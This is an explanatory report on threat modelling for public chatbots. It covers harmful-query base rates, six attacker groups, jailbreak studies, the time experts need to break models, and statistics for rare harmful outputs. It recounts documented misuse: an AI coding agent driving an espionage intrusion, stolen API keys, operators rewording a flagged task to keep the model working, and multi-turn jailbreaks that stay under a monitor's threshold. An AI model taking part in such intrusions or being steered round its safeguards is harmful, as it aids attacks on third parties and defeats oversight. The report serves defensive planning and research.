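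Reports of child sexual exploitation are more strictly defined, because American companies must report apparent cases they learn of to a national clearinghouse. Wired reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had sent 75,027 such reports in the first half of that year, up from 947 in the first half of 2024. Reports rose about 80-fold, while ChatGPT's weekly users grew about fourfold in the year to August 2025. Most of the rise must therefore come from something other than user growth, such as new image features or better detection.

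The 2025 count averages about 415 reports a day, or one for every six million messages at mid-2025 volume. A planner can treat this as a minimum for that kind of harm, since it includes only what OpenAI found.

Two public collections of conversations give much higher rates. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains a million conversations from websites where anyone could try 25 language models. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged about 5% of the conversations. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) contains conversations from people who got free use of OpenAI's models in return for letting researchers keep the text. Automated tools flagged more than 10% of the users' messages as toxic.

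If 10% of ChatGPT's messages were harmful, it would receive at least 300 million harmful messages a day, which is almost certainly far too high. Toxicity tools look for sexual, hateful or violent language, so they can flag a crime novel and miss a polite question about untraceable poisons. The websites were also free to use without an account, which probably attracted people who wanted to test a model's limits or write things they would not want linked to their names. The collections are still valuable because outsiders can read the conversations, but they only cover visitors to two research websites in the early days of chatbots.

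### From daily messages to harmful queries

None of these sources gives the number needed for a threat model, so a provider has to measure its own traffic. It can have people read a random sample of messages, but this is expensive when harmful messages are rare, because the sample must be large. If one message in 10,000 is harmful, a sample of 10,000 has more than a one-in-three chance of containing none. If reviewers find none in a sample of that size, the true rate could still be as high as about three in 10,000, at 95% confidence. At three billion messages a day, that would be about 900,000 harmful ones.

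Providers can save effort by letting a classifier search first and then correcting its count for two kinds of error. Precision is the share of flagged messages that really are harmful. Recall is the share of all harmful messages that the classifier flags. The corrected estimate is:

harmful messages = flagged messages × precision ÷ recall

Suppose a classifier flags 0.1% of three billion daily messages, or three million. Reviewers read a random sample of the flagged messages and judge one in ten to be harmful, so about 300,000 of the three million are harmful. Such low precision is normal when harm is rare. Tests suggest that the classifier catches half of all harmful messages, so it misses another 300,000, for a total of about 600,000 a day. The percentages in this example are invented.

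Recall is the least certain of these numbers, so the estimate should be a range. The table varies recall and volume while holding the flagged share and precision fixed.

| Recall (invented) | Harmful messages a day, out of 3 billion | Harmful messages a day, out of 5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 375,000 | 625,000 |
| 50% | 600,000 | 1 million |
| 25% | 1.2 million | 2 million |

The range is 375,000 to 2 million. A dashboard that counted only flags would show three million in every row of the middle column, whether the classifier missed 75,000 harmful messages a day or 900,000. A provider can also lower the flagged count by using a worse classifier.

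To estimate recall, a team has to look for harmful messages among those the classifier didn't flag. In the middle row, about one in 10,000 of these messages is harmful, so reading a random sample again finds very few. Teams can look where misses are more likely, such as among messages that scored just below the classifier's threshold, conversations that users reported, and accounts already banned for something else. They can also send their own harmful test queries and count how many the classifier catches. This tends to overstate recall, because a team can only write the kinds of query it has thought of.

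Better estimates of recall would help more than better user totals. Using 1.2 billion users instead of 1 billion changes the result by 20%, while using 25% recall instead of 80% changes it by more than a factor of three.

### Shares of users and shares of messages

OpenAI's figures for emotional reliance show that the share of users affected can be much larger than the share of messages. About 15 of every 10,000 weekly users, or 0.15%, show signs of it. At the mid-2025 average of 25 messages a week, 10,000 users send 250,000 messages, of which 0.03%, or 75, show the signs. That is about five such messages for each of the 15 users, and the rest of their messages look ordinary. A planner who mistakenly applied the 0.15% to three billion daily messages would expect 4.5 million messages with these signs each day instead of 900,000.

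The same division would mislead for suicide, because OpenAI defined the two shares differently. The share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and thoughts of suicide without a plan.

An average of five messages per person can also hide a very uneven distribution. Suppose a service receives 600,000 harmful queries a day. Automated scripts on 1,000 accounts send 500 each, and another 100,000 users send one each. If the provider bans the 1,000 accounts, the number of harmful queries falls by 83%, but the number of users sending them falls by only about 1%.

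A team should count harmful queries and the accounts that send them, and measure the share of those queries that comes from the busiest 1% of those accounts. If a few accounts send most of the harmful queries, the provider can investigate them one by one. If many accounts send only a few each, the provider will have almost no history on each person and has to rely on how the model answers. Duplicate accounts can make concentrated traffic look spread out, so the figures are more reliable when the provider can link accounts that share a payment card or a device.

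### Why most of the people asking may not be attackers

The definition of a harmful query ignores motive, so the count includes novelists, worried parents and students who have just watched a documentary. No published figures are broken down by motive, but probably few of the people who ask about the worst crimes intend to commit them. Suppose 10,000 people a day, another invented number, ask how to poison someone without being caught. If they all meant it, there would be more than 3.6 million planned poisonings a year, several times the total number of homicides recorded worldwide. The argument is weaker for fraud, which is common and which a chatbot can help with directly.

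Some harmful queries come from people testing the service, such as security researchers, journalists, and users who want to know if a jailbreak they saw on social media works. These queries can arrive in bursts after a popular post, and a team that measures its base rate during a burst will get an inflated figure. The team should measure over several months and, where possible, separate out known testers, including its own.

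Other users are in distress, and OpenAI's figures suggest that this group is large. These users are themselves the people most at risk, and treating them as attackers could make things worse. A bare refusal gives someone who asks about fatal doses no reason to talk to anybody, and a ban ends a conversation in which they might have accepted help.

OpenAI trains its models to respond with empathy and point people toward crisis lines, and it moves some sensitive conversations to models that handle them more safely. THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025) lists the helplines as 988 in the United States, Samaritans in the United Kingdom and findahelpline.com elsewhere. It also describes human review for cases of possible harm to others. Human review makes sense for these cases because a threat to a third person may require someone to step in, while a user in crisis needs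 a good reply within seconds.

The provider usually can't tell what kind of person is asking, so the model's default answer has to be acceptable for all of them. If someone asks about a fatal dose, the model could decline to give the number, explain the warning signs of an overdose, and mention poison control and a crisis line. This would help a frightened parent or someone who is thinking of suicide, while giving little help to a poisoner. A nurse with a legitimate reason to ask would have to look the number up elsewhere. That is a small inconvenience for one nurse, but across a billion users it affects many people who have done nothing wrong.

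OpenAI estimates that changes to its default model in 2025 led to a 65% drop in the rate of answers about suicide and self-harm that fell short of its standards. It does not give the rate before or after, so nobody outside the company can work out how many poor answers remain. On a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the updated model met the standards 91% of the time, up from 77% for its predecessor. The remaining 9% cannot be applied to the 1.5 million daily messages in the table, because OpenAI chose the test conversations for their difficulty and says the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. The standards also involve judgment, and clinicians who rated the same answers about mental health, suicide and emotional reliance agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time.

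## Deciding which attackers to assume

The same number of harmful queries can come from people who give up after one refusal or from people who keep trying for weeks. A team therefore has to decide which attackers its safeguards should withstand, including how often it assumes they can try and what it assumes they already know.

### Six groups that a public service meets

The entries in this table are planning judgments rather than measurements.

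| Group | Goal | Skill at getting past safeguards | Tries and accounts | Cost of a ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curious users | To see what the model will do | Low | A few tries on one account | A nuisance, since they lose their saved chats |
| People in distress | Relief, information or a way to hurt themselves | Low | A few tries, or many over several weeks, on one account | Possibly severe, if they have nobody else to talk to |
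| Hobbyists who share jailbreaks | The puzzle, and credit from other hobbyists | Moderate to high | Hundreds of tries on a few accounts | Low |
| Criminals | Usually money | Low to high | Thousands of automated tries on many accounts, some of them stolen | Low, since they can buy or steal another account |
| Novices who want to cause mass harm | Knowledge they can't get or use without help | Low, but they can copy other people's jailbreaks | Dozens of tries over months, on one or two accounts | High if the provider alerts the police, otherwise low |
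| State-backed groups | Secrets, influence or sabotage | High | As many as the work needs, on accounts they rotate | Low for one account, higher if the provider exposes the whole operation |

Many of the people who tested the car dealership's chatbot in 2023 were probably just curious because they had heard that it would talk about anything. A plain refusal is usually enough to stop users like these.

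People in distress can look like attackers in the logs, because someone thinking about suicide may reword a refused question several times. For these users, the threat model should list cold or careless replies as failures, along with answers that supply a suicide method.

Criminals often want help with ordinary writing. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scammers who used ChatGPT to make their messages more engaging and less obviously written by a non-native speaker. One network's opening message, a reply to a stranger's Facebook post, was about golf. A request to polish a message like that needs no jailbreak, because the model has no reason to refuse it.

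Other criminals use models to break into computers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Some of it came from suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money to keep it private. One of them used AI agents to do nearly all the work of breaking into a software company and taking data belonging to about 200 of its business customers.

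Novices who want to cause mass harm are the hardest group to document. Anthropic has blocked attempts to use its models for research that could have led to biological weapons, according to WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*. But a provider can't tell from a blocked request whether the person was a novice or would have carried out an attack. Providers plan for this group, even if such users are very rare, because one successful attack could kill many people.

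The best-known case of state-backed misuse is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, labelled GTG-1002, and suspected was the work of a state-sponsored group. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes how the attackers connected Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to standard security-testing tools. The agent scanned for services exposed to the internet, exploited a flaw in a public web server, collected keys and access tokens from the systems behind it, and used them to move further into the network. The human operators chose the overall direction and controlled the final download of stolen data, but left many of the decisions in between to the agent. The attackers compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries.

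State-linked groups also use chatbots for propaganda. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts behind a Russian and an Iranian campaign. The Russian operators had set up a fake research center in Latin America and recruited local people to work for it. OpenAI found that these employees apparently did not know who was behind the center (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). The employees also wrote much of what the center published, so OpenAI's logs covered only part of the operation.

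### Skill is a weak guide to danger

Technical skill may be a poor basis for ranking these groups and choosing which one to design the safeguards for. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each user's actions to a standard catalogue of attack techniques and gave each user a risk score. Technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, so it accounted for about 8% of the variation in it.

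The number of techniques was not a much better guide to risk. The typical user in the study used AI for 16 techniques. The GTG-1002 attackers used it for 30 and got the highest possible risk score, but several users rated low-risk used it for more than 30. GTG-1002 was dangerous because its operators had built software that let the agent carry out successive stages of an attack without waiting for instructions.

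The study includes only people whom Anthropic caught and whose activity it could describe in detail, so it misses anyone who avoided detection. It also relies on Claude to grade the users' skill from their prompts and their use of tools. The share of users with at least a medium risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the study to 56% in the second, but Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase.

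Individual cases also make it harder to tell the groups apart. Anthropic traced one espionage operation against about 50 organizations to a Chinese-speaking team that included two undergraduates. A single French-speaking activist attacked 42 political parties, media outlets and other organizations, and got inside at least 14. The activist wanted to expose political opponents rather than make money, but for planning purposes belongs with the criminals because they use similar methods. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable or new, so they show what attackers can do but not how often they do it.

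A threat model should describe what attackers can do with the service. For example, "a person with no security training who can run an agent for 30 hours" is more useful than "a low-skilled attacker".

### How attackers get around a ban

A provider's strongest response to a curious user is to close the account, and organized attackers expect this. Anthropic found that people running influence operations used VPNs (services that disguise a user's location), registered with foreign phone numbers and rotated their accounts. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* that the Russian users OpenAI banned in August 2026 for promoting a dubious think tank had also used VPNs.

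Attackers can also switch to another company's model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) described the return of a probably Russian operation that the company had caught before. This time the operators used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other video-making models. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), published in February, noted that attackers may use different models at different stages of their work. If they already have accounts elsewhere, a ban may delay them by only an afternoon.

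Some attackers use stolen API keys instead of opening an account. Software sends an API key when it uses a model through a provider's programming interface. The key works like a password, and the provider also uses it to determine whom to bill. The French-speaking activist wrote a program that searched public software packages for keys that companies had left in them by mistake. The program then spread the activist's queries across the stolen keys, where they mixed with the owners' queries. The campaign ran this way for a month. In one of the ShinyHunters cases, an attacker used a victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organizations.

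An attacker with a stolen API key uses the model for free, and the queries are logged under the victim's account. If the provider cancels the key, the victim's product stops working and the attacker switches to another stolen key. Account history is useful against ordinary users, but it can mislead the provider here because the history is the victim's.

Bans can still do real damage to an operation. Anthropic linked about 70 fake news websites to a single account, which a French advertising agency had used to automate its writing. The sites had published at least 8,913 articles in around 20 languages, but Anthropic removed the account before they had attracted many real readers. A provider can also make it harder for operators to start again by publishing their methods and sharing its findings with other companies.

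### What researchers let attackers do

Academic papers on jailbreaks also make assumptions about the attacker that can differ a great deal from the conditions in a public service.

A black-box attacker can only send text and read the replies, like any user of ChatGPT. A white-box attacker also has the model's weights, and can calculate how each small change to a query would affect the chance of a harmful answer. In their survey, Xu and colleagues found that most published attacks need only black-box access. They also allow a black-box attacker to use a surrogate, another model that the attacker controls. An attacker could develop a jailbreak on an open-weight model and then try it on a public service, so keeping the service's weights secret does not rule out white-box methods.

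Xu and colleagues leave out attackers who can retrain the model or write the opening words of its answer, which is reasonable for a chat app. A provider that lets deployers do either has to add such attackers to its threat model.

Researchers also distinguish between attacks in one message and attacks spread over a conversation, where each message can look harmless. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested a monitor designed to catch attacks of the second kind. It scores each message for signs of harm, keeps a running total, and stops the conversation if the total gets too high. The monitor missed 87.9% of the successful jailbreaks because the attacker had divided the task into pieces that kept the total below the limit.

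A fixed attacker sends queries from a prepared list. An adaptive attacker studies how the safeguards respond and changes the attack. Adapting does not always take technical skill. One Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic used Claude to help run a propaganda operation at a radio station, including scoring the staff's articles by political criteria. When Claude flagged the political weighting, the operator gave it a neutral name and kept using it, according to Anthropic. Claude also refused to name real people as militants, so the operator switched to claims from anonymous sources.

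Reš, Kaška and colleagues (2026), in *AlcaTRAz*, divide attackers into three levels by what they know:

- An unaware attacker prepares jailbreaks for the bare model and does not know that it has an extra defence.
- An aware attacker knows what kind of defence is in place but not its exact settings.
- A fully informed attacker knows the settings too, and can keep adjusting an attack until it gets through.

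Attackers on a public service are unlikely to stay unaware of its filter for long. Anyone who gets a refusal learns that something caused it, and a patient user can work out roughly what the filter reacts to by sending slightly different versions of a query and comparing the results. Providers also describe their safeguards in public documents. An attacker could become fully informed if an employee leaked the details, or if the provider used a classifier that anyone can download.

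### Defences that face only weak attackers

Reš and colleagues tested their defence only against fixed attacks, by attackers who did not know about it. The defence inserts punctuation at chosen points in a user's message, which disrupts many jailbreaks but usually leaves ordinary questions understandable. They tried it on 33 open-weight models against 22 types of attack. Compared with three other defences, it had the best combined score for safety and usefulness in 73.4% of the pairings of model and attack. The researchers acknowledge this limitation in their tests and recommend their method as one layer among several.

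*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (Niloy and Rahaman, 2026) describes an attacker who can send many queries and learn from the replies, but in the experiments each of seven small models received each of 250 prepared prompts only once. The most effective defence was a standing instruction to refuse harmful requests however the user words them. It cut the attack success rate from 50% to 10% on one model, but that result comes from 20 prompts and an automated grader with known faults. The result also does not show what would happen if the attacker read the refusal and tried something else.

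Pratap and colleagues also used fixed prompts, but to test existing defences. They sent 100 jailbreaks from more than 40 public sources to six open-weight models protected by these defences. The prompts were fluent English, with role-play or invented scenarios, while most of the defences were designed to stop strings of odd-looking text. One filter, designed to catch statistically unusual wording, flagged none of the prompts in 3,000 trials. Another defence, which randomly changes some of the characters in a message, made the attacks succeed more often.

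A test with weak attackers can therefore show that a defence is bad, but not that it is good. If a filter fails against prompts that anyone can copy from a website, it will also fail against an expert. If it blocks them, the team has learned only that those prompts do not work, and an adaptive attacker would use different ones.

None of the three papers, all from 2026, tested a defence against somebody who was trying to beat it, though three papers are too few to show how common weak tests are across the field. When a vendor offers a filter with a high success rate, the buyer should ask whether the testers knew how it worked, how many times they could try, and whether they changed their attacks after each failure.

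### One skilled finder, many unskilled users

Hobbyists matter out of proportion to their numbers because they publish what they find. People were sharing jailbreaks within weeks of ChatGPT's release. In *Do Anything Now*, which first appeared in 2023, Shen and colleagues analyzed 1,405 jailbreak prompts posted online between December 2022 and December 2023. They identified 28 accounts whose owners kept improving their prompts for more than 100 days. Five of the prompts worked about 95% of the time against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest had been online for over 240 days.

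Providers have since retired or replaced those models, so the success rates are out of date. But Pratap and colleagues' 40 public sources show that a few people still do the difficult work and many others copy it.

Suppose one expert spends seven hours finding a universal jailbreak, which works across a whole class of harmful requests, and a hypothetical 1,000 people then use it. That comes to about 25 seconds of expert work per user. The time needed to find a jailbreak protects a service from unskilled attackers only until somebody publishes one. After that, protection depends on how quickly the provider notices and fixes the problem.

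Sharing also helps the provider, whose staff can read the same forums. Xu and colleagues note that jailbreaks designed by people often reuse the same patterns, which makes them easier to detect. A criminal with a valuable jailbreak therefore has a reason to keep it private or sell it to only a few buyers. Published jailbreaks tend to reach more people but may stop working sooner than private ones.

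Attackers share tools as well as wording. After Anthropic disclosed the GTG-1002 campaign, it found that freely available software such as PentAGI could reproduce much of what the attackers had built to run their agent. Several operations in Anthropic's September 2026 report ran on public software of this kind, so a threat model that assumes only governments can automate an attack is out of date.

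### Ten minutes, then seven hours

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has some of the best public evidence on how well skilled attackers do against commercial safeguards. Its experts work with the leading companies and search for universal jailbreaks. By December 2025 they had found one in every system they had tested, according to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025).

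The institute compared two leading models released six months apart, using requests for help with biological misuse. For the older model, an expert needed about 10 minutes to find and apply a public jailbreak, which worked on 98% of the requests. For the newer model, the experts had to invent an attack. This took more than seven hours, and the attack worked on 89% of the requests. Much of the difference arises because somebody else had already found and shared the older model's jailbreak, and the 10 minutes do not include the time spent finding it originally.

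Protection also varied within a single model. The experts needed about five hours to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse and only 10 minutes for another kind of harm. In *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), the head of the institute's team attributed this difference to companies' investment in protecting against a narrow set of dangerous requests. Between two companies' recent models, the time for biological misuse ranged from about 30 minutes to about five hours.

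More capable models were not much safer by default. Using data from a public competition, the institute compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attack. Capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance, so a provider cannot assume that its next model will be free of the current one's weaknesses.

The results from 2026 are similar, though the tests focused more on hacking. Experts at the institute spent six hours developing a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. It worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including tasks in which the model acted as an agent. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version, as Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber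 evaluation* reported. For GPT-5.6, the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours, according to the security vendor Penligent's account of OpenAI's documentation. OpenAI fixed the specific attacks, but the institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) compared four leading models by how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The researchers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were much cheaper to break, and the most expensive model cost more than a hundred times as much to break as the cheapest.

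FAR.AI's result for GPT-5.6 Sol does not contradict the institute's. OpenAI had fixed the jailbreaks that the institute reported before launch, and a different team with a limited budget might not find new ones. Failing to break the model for $14,000 also does not show that nobody can break it, since that sum is a modest expense for a criminal group that hopes to extort millions.

### What an hour of expert time measures

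Davies called the time needed to break a model "a pretty rough metric". It works best for comparisons. If the same team needs 10 minutes for one model and seven hours for another, the second is almost certainly harder to break. A provider can also use the figure to check whether an expensive new safeguard has made any difference.

The seven hours that the institute's experts took to develop an attack do not show how long a novice would need. The institute expects that a novice would take far longer to develop a similar one. However, only one person has to discover a jailbreak, and a novice who finds it on a forum might need only a few minutes to use it.

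Counting hours of human work also leaves out the work done by computers. In a test described in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, experts at the AI Security Institute used an algorithm to send a chatbot thousands of automated queries until it gave instructions for making anthrax. In February 2026 the institute announced an automated technique, called Boundary Point Jailbreaking, that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Such tools can reduce the hours an expert needs even if the safeguards have not changed. A provider should therefore record the number of queries, the cost of computing and the number of accounts as well as the time. The number of accounts matters because thousands of queries should be easy to notice when they come from one account, but may not be when they are spread over hundreds of stolen keys.

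The attackers are also improving. Davies said that whenever defenders made progress, his team came up with more sophisticated attacks. If the experts were better by the time they tested the newer model, the rise from 10 minutes to seven hours understates how much its safeguards had improved. For the same reason, safeguards that took the team seven hours to get past in 2025 might take it two hours a year later.

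The time it takes to find a jailbreak does not measure harm. In its comparison, the institute counted how often a model complied with a request, and it warns that compliance may not indicate risk, because an answer could be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use.

### A default for a large service, and a weaker one for a small product

The left column of the table is a starting point for a general-purpose assistant with millions of users. The right column is for a product that does one job, such as a hypothetical garden center's chat window that answers questions about plants, has no tools and allows 20 messages per visit.

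| Question | Large public service | Small, narrow product |
|---|---|---|
| Who sends harmful queries? | All six groups | Mostly curious users, people in distress and people looking for free use of a model |
| What access do they have? | Black-box, with open-weight models to practice on | Black-box |
| What do they know about the safeguards? | How they work in general, and every detail where a success could kill many people | That the product refuses some requests |
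| How long do they keep trying? | For months, over many conversations, with automated tools | For one or two visits |
| How many accounts do they have? | Enough to replace any that the provider bans | One, or none if the product needs no account |
| Where do their jailbreaks come from? | Experts develop them for this service and others copy them | They copy public ones |

A large service should worry most about a novice who wants to cause mass harm and has an expert's jailbreak. Planning only for the novice's own skills would make the safeguards look stronger than they are. The team should therefore have experts test its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons, giving them full details of how the safeguards work and weeks to keep trying.

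Applying the same standard to every attacker would be wasteful. No filter will stop a determined scammer from getting help with a friendly message about golf, and a provider that tried would block many messages between real friends. For fraud, a realistic aim is to make large-scale use expensive and easy to detect. State-backed groups have their own experts, and in the documented cases they mostly used public models to do more work with fewer people. A provider can watch for that work, such as an agent that scans government networks all night.

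The garden center has good reason to assume weaker attackers. Somebody who wants help with a crime gains little from its chat window, because a general-purpose assistant is free and allows longer conversations. The model provider's safeguards also still apply. A small business that paid for months of expert testing would be protecting something that few skilled attackers want.

That argument depends on the product staying narrow in practice, and the dealership's chatbot reportedly did not. A deployer should test its product with a few dozen unrelated questions before relying on the weaker assumptions. It should return to the stronger assumptions if it switches to an open-weight model without the provider's filters, tells the model to be more permissive, or adds tools that can read private data or send messages.

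The weaker assumptions also apply only to harmful queries. Even a small deployer has an API key that capable criminals want. Anthropic described a Russian-speaking attacker who tricked one AI company's automated testing system into revealing its keys, then tried similar methods on about 30 other AI companies in four days. The garden center can reasonably assume that nobody will spend seven hours trying to get a poison recipe out of its plant assistant, but it should still keep its API key where the assistant cannot read it.

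## Calculating the chance that some query succeeds

Once a team has estimated how many harmful queries will arrive and who will send them, it can work out how likely the safeguards are to fail. The simplest calculation assumes that every harmful query has the same chance, p, of getting a harmful answer, and that one result does not affect the next. The chance that n queries all fail to get one is (1 − p)^n, so:

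chance of at least one harmful answer = 1 − (1 − p)^n

The table gives the results when p is one in a million.

| Tries | Average number of harmful answers | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 3 million | 3 | 95% |
| 10 million | 10 | More than 99.99% |

If each query has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, a million queries produce one on average. The chance of getting at least one is only 63%, because some runs of a million produce several and others produce none. The average is n × p, where n is the number of queries and p is the chance that each one succeeds. This average is a good approximation of the chance of at least one success only when it is far below one.

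Suppose a service receives 600,000 harmful queries a day (an invented figure) and p, the chance that any one of them gets a harmful answer, is one in a million. The chance of at least one harmful answer is then 45% in a day and more than 98% in a week. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that events nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent once a model is widely used.

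For a common harm such as fraud, the chance that at least one query succeeds at a large service is always close to 100%, so the average number of harmful answers is more useful for planning. For biological weapons, the chance of any success matters more, because even one is too many.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose a team sends a model 3,000 harmful queries and gets no harmful answers. If the true rate of harmful answers were 0.1%, the team would have about a 5% chance of getting none, since 0.999^3,000 is about 0.05. At the usual 95% confidence level, the test rules out only rates above about 0.1%. A rate of 0.1% would mean 1,000 harmful answers in a million similar queries.

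Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the upper limit after n clean tests is about 3/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for medical trials in which no patient had a particular side effect. The limit is not an estimate of the true rate, which could be much lower or even zero. But to lower the limit to one in a million, the team would need about three million clean tests.

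*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) applied the same reasoning to language models solving simple math problems. Some models made no mistakes in a million runs of a problem type, but their true error rate could still be as high as 5.3 per million. This limit is higher than the one from the rule of three because it uses a stricter confidence level.

The rule also applies to subgroups, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety. If a team divides its 3,000 queries equally among ten kinds of harm, it has 300 for each, so the limit for each kind is 1%. A provider that reports one overall figure may have tested the most dangerous subject very little.

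The limit also depends on how reliably the grader detects harmful answers. If it misses half of them, the limit after 3,000 clean tests doubles to 0.2%. The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. A team might produce 3,000 queries by rewording 30 requests 100 times each. If all the rewordings of a request succeed or fail together, the team has effectively run 30 tests, and the limit is about 10%.

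### Why one value of p is not enough

A query's elicitation probability is the chance that sending it once produces a harmful behavior. This probability is often between zero and one because the software picks words at random. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, to five small open-weight models. When Llama 3.1 8B always used the most likely word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When it chose words at random and received each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. For the most resistant model, Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 18%.

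Elicitation probabilities also vary greatly between queries with the same meaning. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary rewordings of nearly every request. Rewording one request raised its estimated probability on Llama 3.1 8B from about one in eight million to 28%.

An average doesn't show this variation. Two services could both have an average elicitation probability of 0.1%, even if every query on the first has a probability of 0.1%, while on the second one query in 1,000 always works and the rest never do. If people send random queries once each, both services give the same number of harmful answers on average. But an attacker who finds the bad query on the second service can use it every time, while an attacker on the first needs about 700 tries for an even chance of success.

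In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much this variation matters when attackers keep trying. They tested 159 harmful requests using three automated attack methods, two models and two graders. They used 100 tries per request to predict the share of requests that would succeed at least once in 1,000 tries.

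The baseline put each request's observed success rate into the formula for repeated tries. It missed the true share by 12.04 percentage points on average, and nearly all its errors were underestimates. This happens because a request with a 0.1% chance of succeeding on each try has a 90% chance of failing 100 times in a row. The baseline then puts the request's chance of ever succeeding at zero, although it has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 tries.

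Feng and colleagues instead fitted a beta distribution, a flexible curve that describes how the probabilities vary between requests. This reduced the average error to 1.66 points. In their formula, the share of requests that have never succeeded shrinks slowly as the number of tries rises from n to N:

share unsuccessful after N tries ≈ share unsuccessful after n tries × (n/N)^α

The exponent α comes from the fitted curve. If 40% of requests have not succeeded after 100 tries and α is 0.3 (invented numbers), about 20% will still be unsuccessful after 1,000. Assuming that all requests share a single p would give only 0.01%, which greatly exaggerates the attacker's prospects. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains that the chance of continued failure falls exponentially with the number of tries for any one request, but the average across requests falls much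 more slowly because some have very low success probabilities.

Retries can also change which attack looks most dangerous. Against GPT-4.1 mini, one attack method did worse than another on the first try but had overtaken it by the fifteenth, so a test that allows one try per request would have ranked them in the wrong order.

### Forecasting the worst queries from a small test

A provider also needs to know about queries it has not tested. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), by a team mostly from Anthropic, describes a method for forecasting the highest elicitation probabilities in a large deployment from a test with far fewer queries. Wu and Hilton had already studied how to estimate the probability that a small model produces a rare output, when that probability is too low to measure by random sampling, in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare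 Outputs in Language Models* (2024). Jones and colleagues extended the problem to broader behaviors, such as giving instructions for making a chemical weapon.

Researchers first measure each test query's elicitation probability, the chance that it draws a harmful response. This is more informative than a pass or a fail, because a query that fails may have had a one-in-ten chance of succeeding or a one-in-a-billion chance. They then look at the top 1/n quantile, the value that the elicitation probability reaches or exceeds for one query in n. In a deployment of 100,000 queries, for example, the most dangerous query should have an elicitation probability near the top 0.001% quantile.

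To make the extremes easier to extrapolate, they convert each probability into a score, using natural logarithms:

score = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p and spreads out values of p that are close to zero. A probability of 0.001 has a score of −1.93, 0.1 has a score of −0.83, and 0.9 has a score of 2.25.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives some reason to expect a simple pattern among the highest scores. Let S be the share of queries that score above a given level. If the highest scores behave like those from a Gumbel distribution, one of three standard forms for extremes, then log S falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises:

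log S = a × score + b

The slope a is negative. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and ignore the rest, because ordinary queries reveal little about the extreme ones. At the top 1/n quantile, S is 1/n by definition, so log S is −log n. Substituting this into the line gives −log n = a × score + b, and therefore:

forecast score = −(log n + b)/a

The paper prints this last formula with a minus sign before b, which does not follow from the previous line. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) give the correct version in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. They also infer from a published graph that the original method treats the i-th highest of m scores as the top i/(m + 1) of queries. The team converts a forecast score back into a probability with p = exp(−exp(−score)).

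### A worked example

Suppose a team tests 1,000 queries and finds that the top 1% quantile is 0.001 and the top 0.1% quantile is 0.01. These numbers are invented, and a real fit would use ten points instead of two. When the number of queries rises tenfold, −log p falls by a third, from 6.91 to 4.61. If the straight line continues, −log p will fall by another third with each further tenfold rise.

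| Number of queries | −log p | Highest elicitation probability to expect |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.91 | 0.001 (measured) |
| 1,000 | 4.61 | 0.01 (measured) |
| 10,000 | 3.07 | 0.046 |
| 100,000 | 2.05 | 0.13 |
| 1 million | 1.36 | 0.26 |

No query in the test had a probability of succeeding much above 1%, but in 100,000 queries the team should expect one with a probability of about 13%. An attacker who found that query and sent it five times would have an even chance of succeeding at least once.

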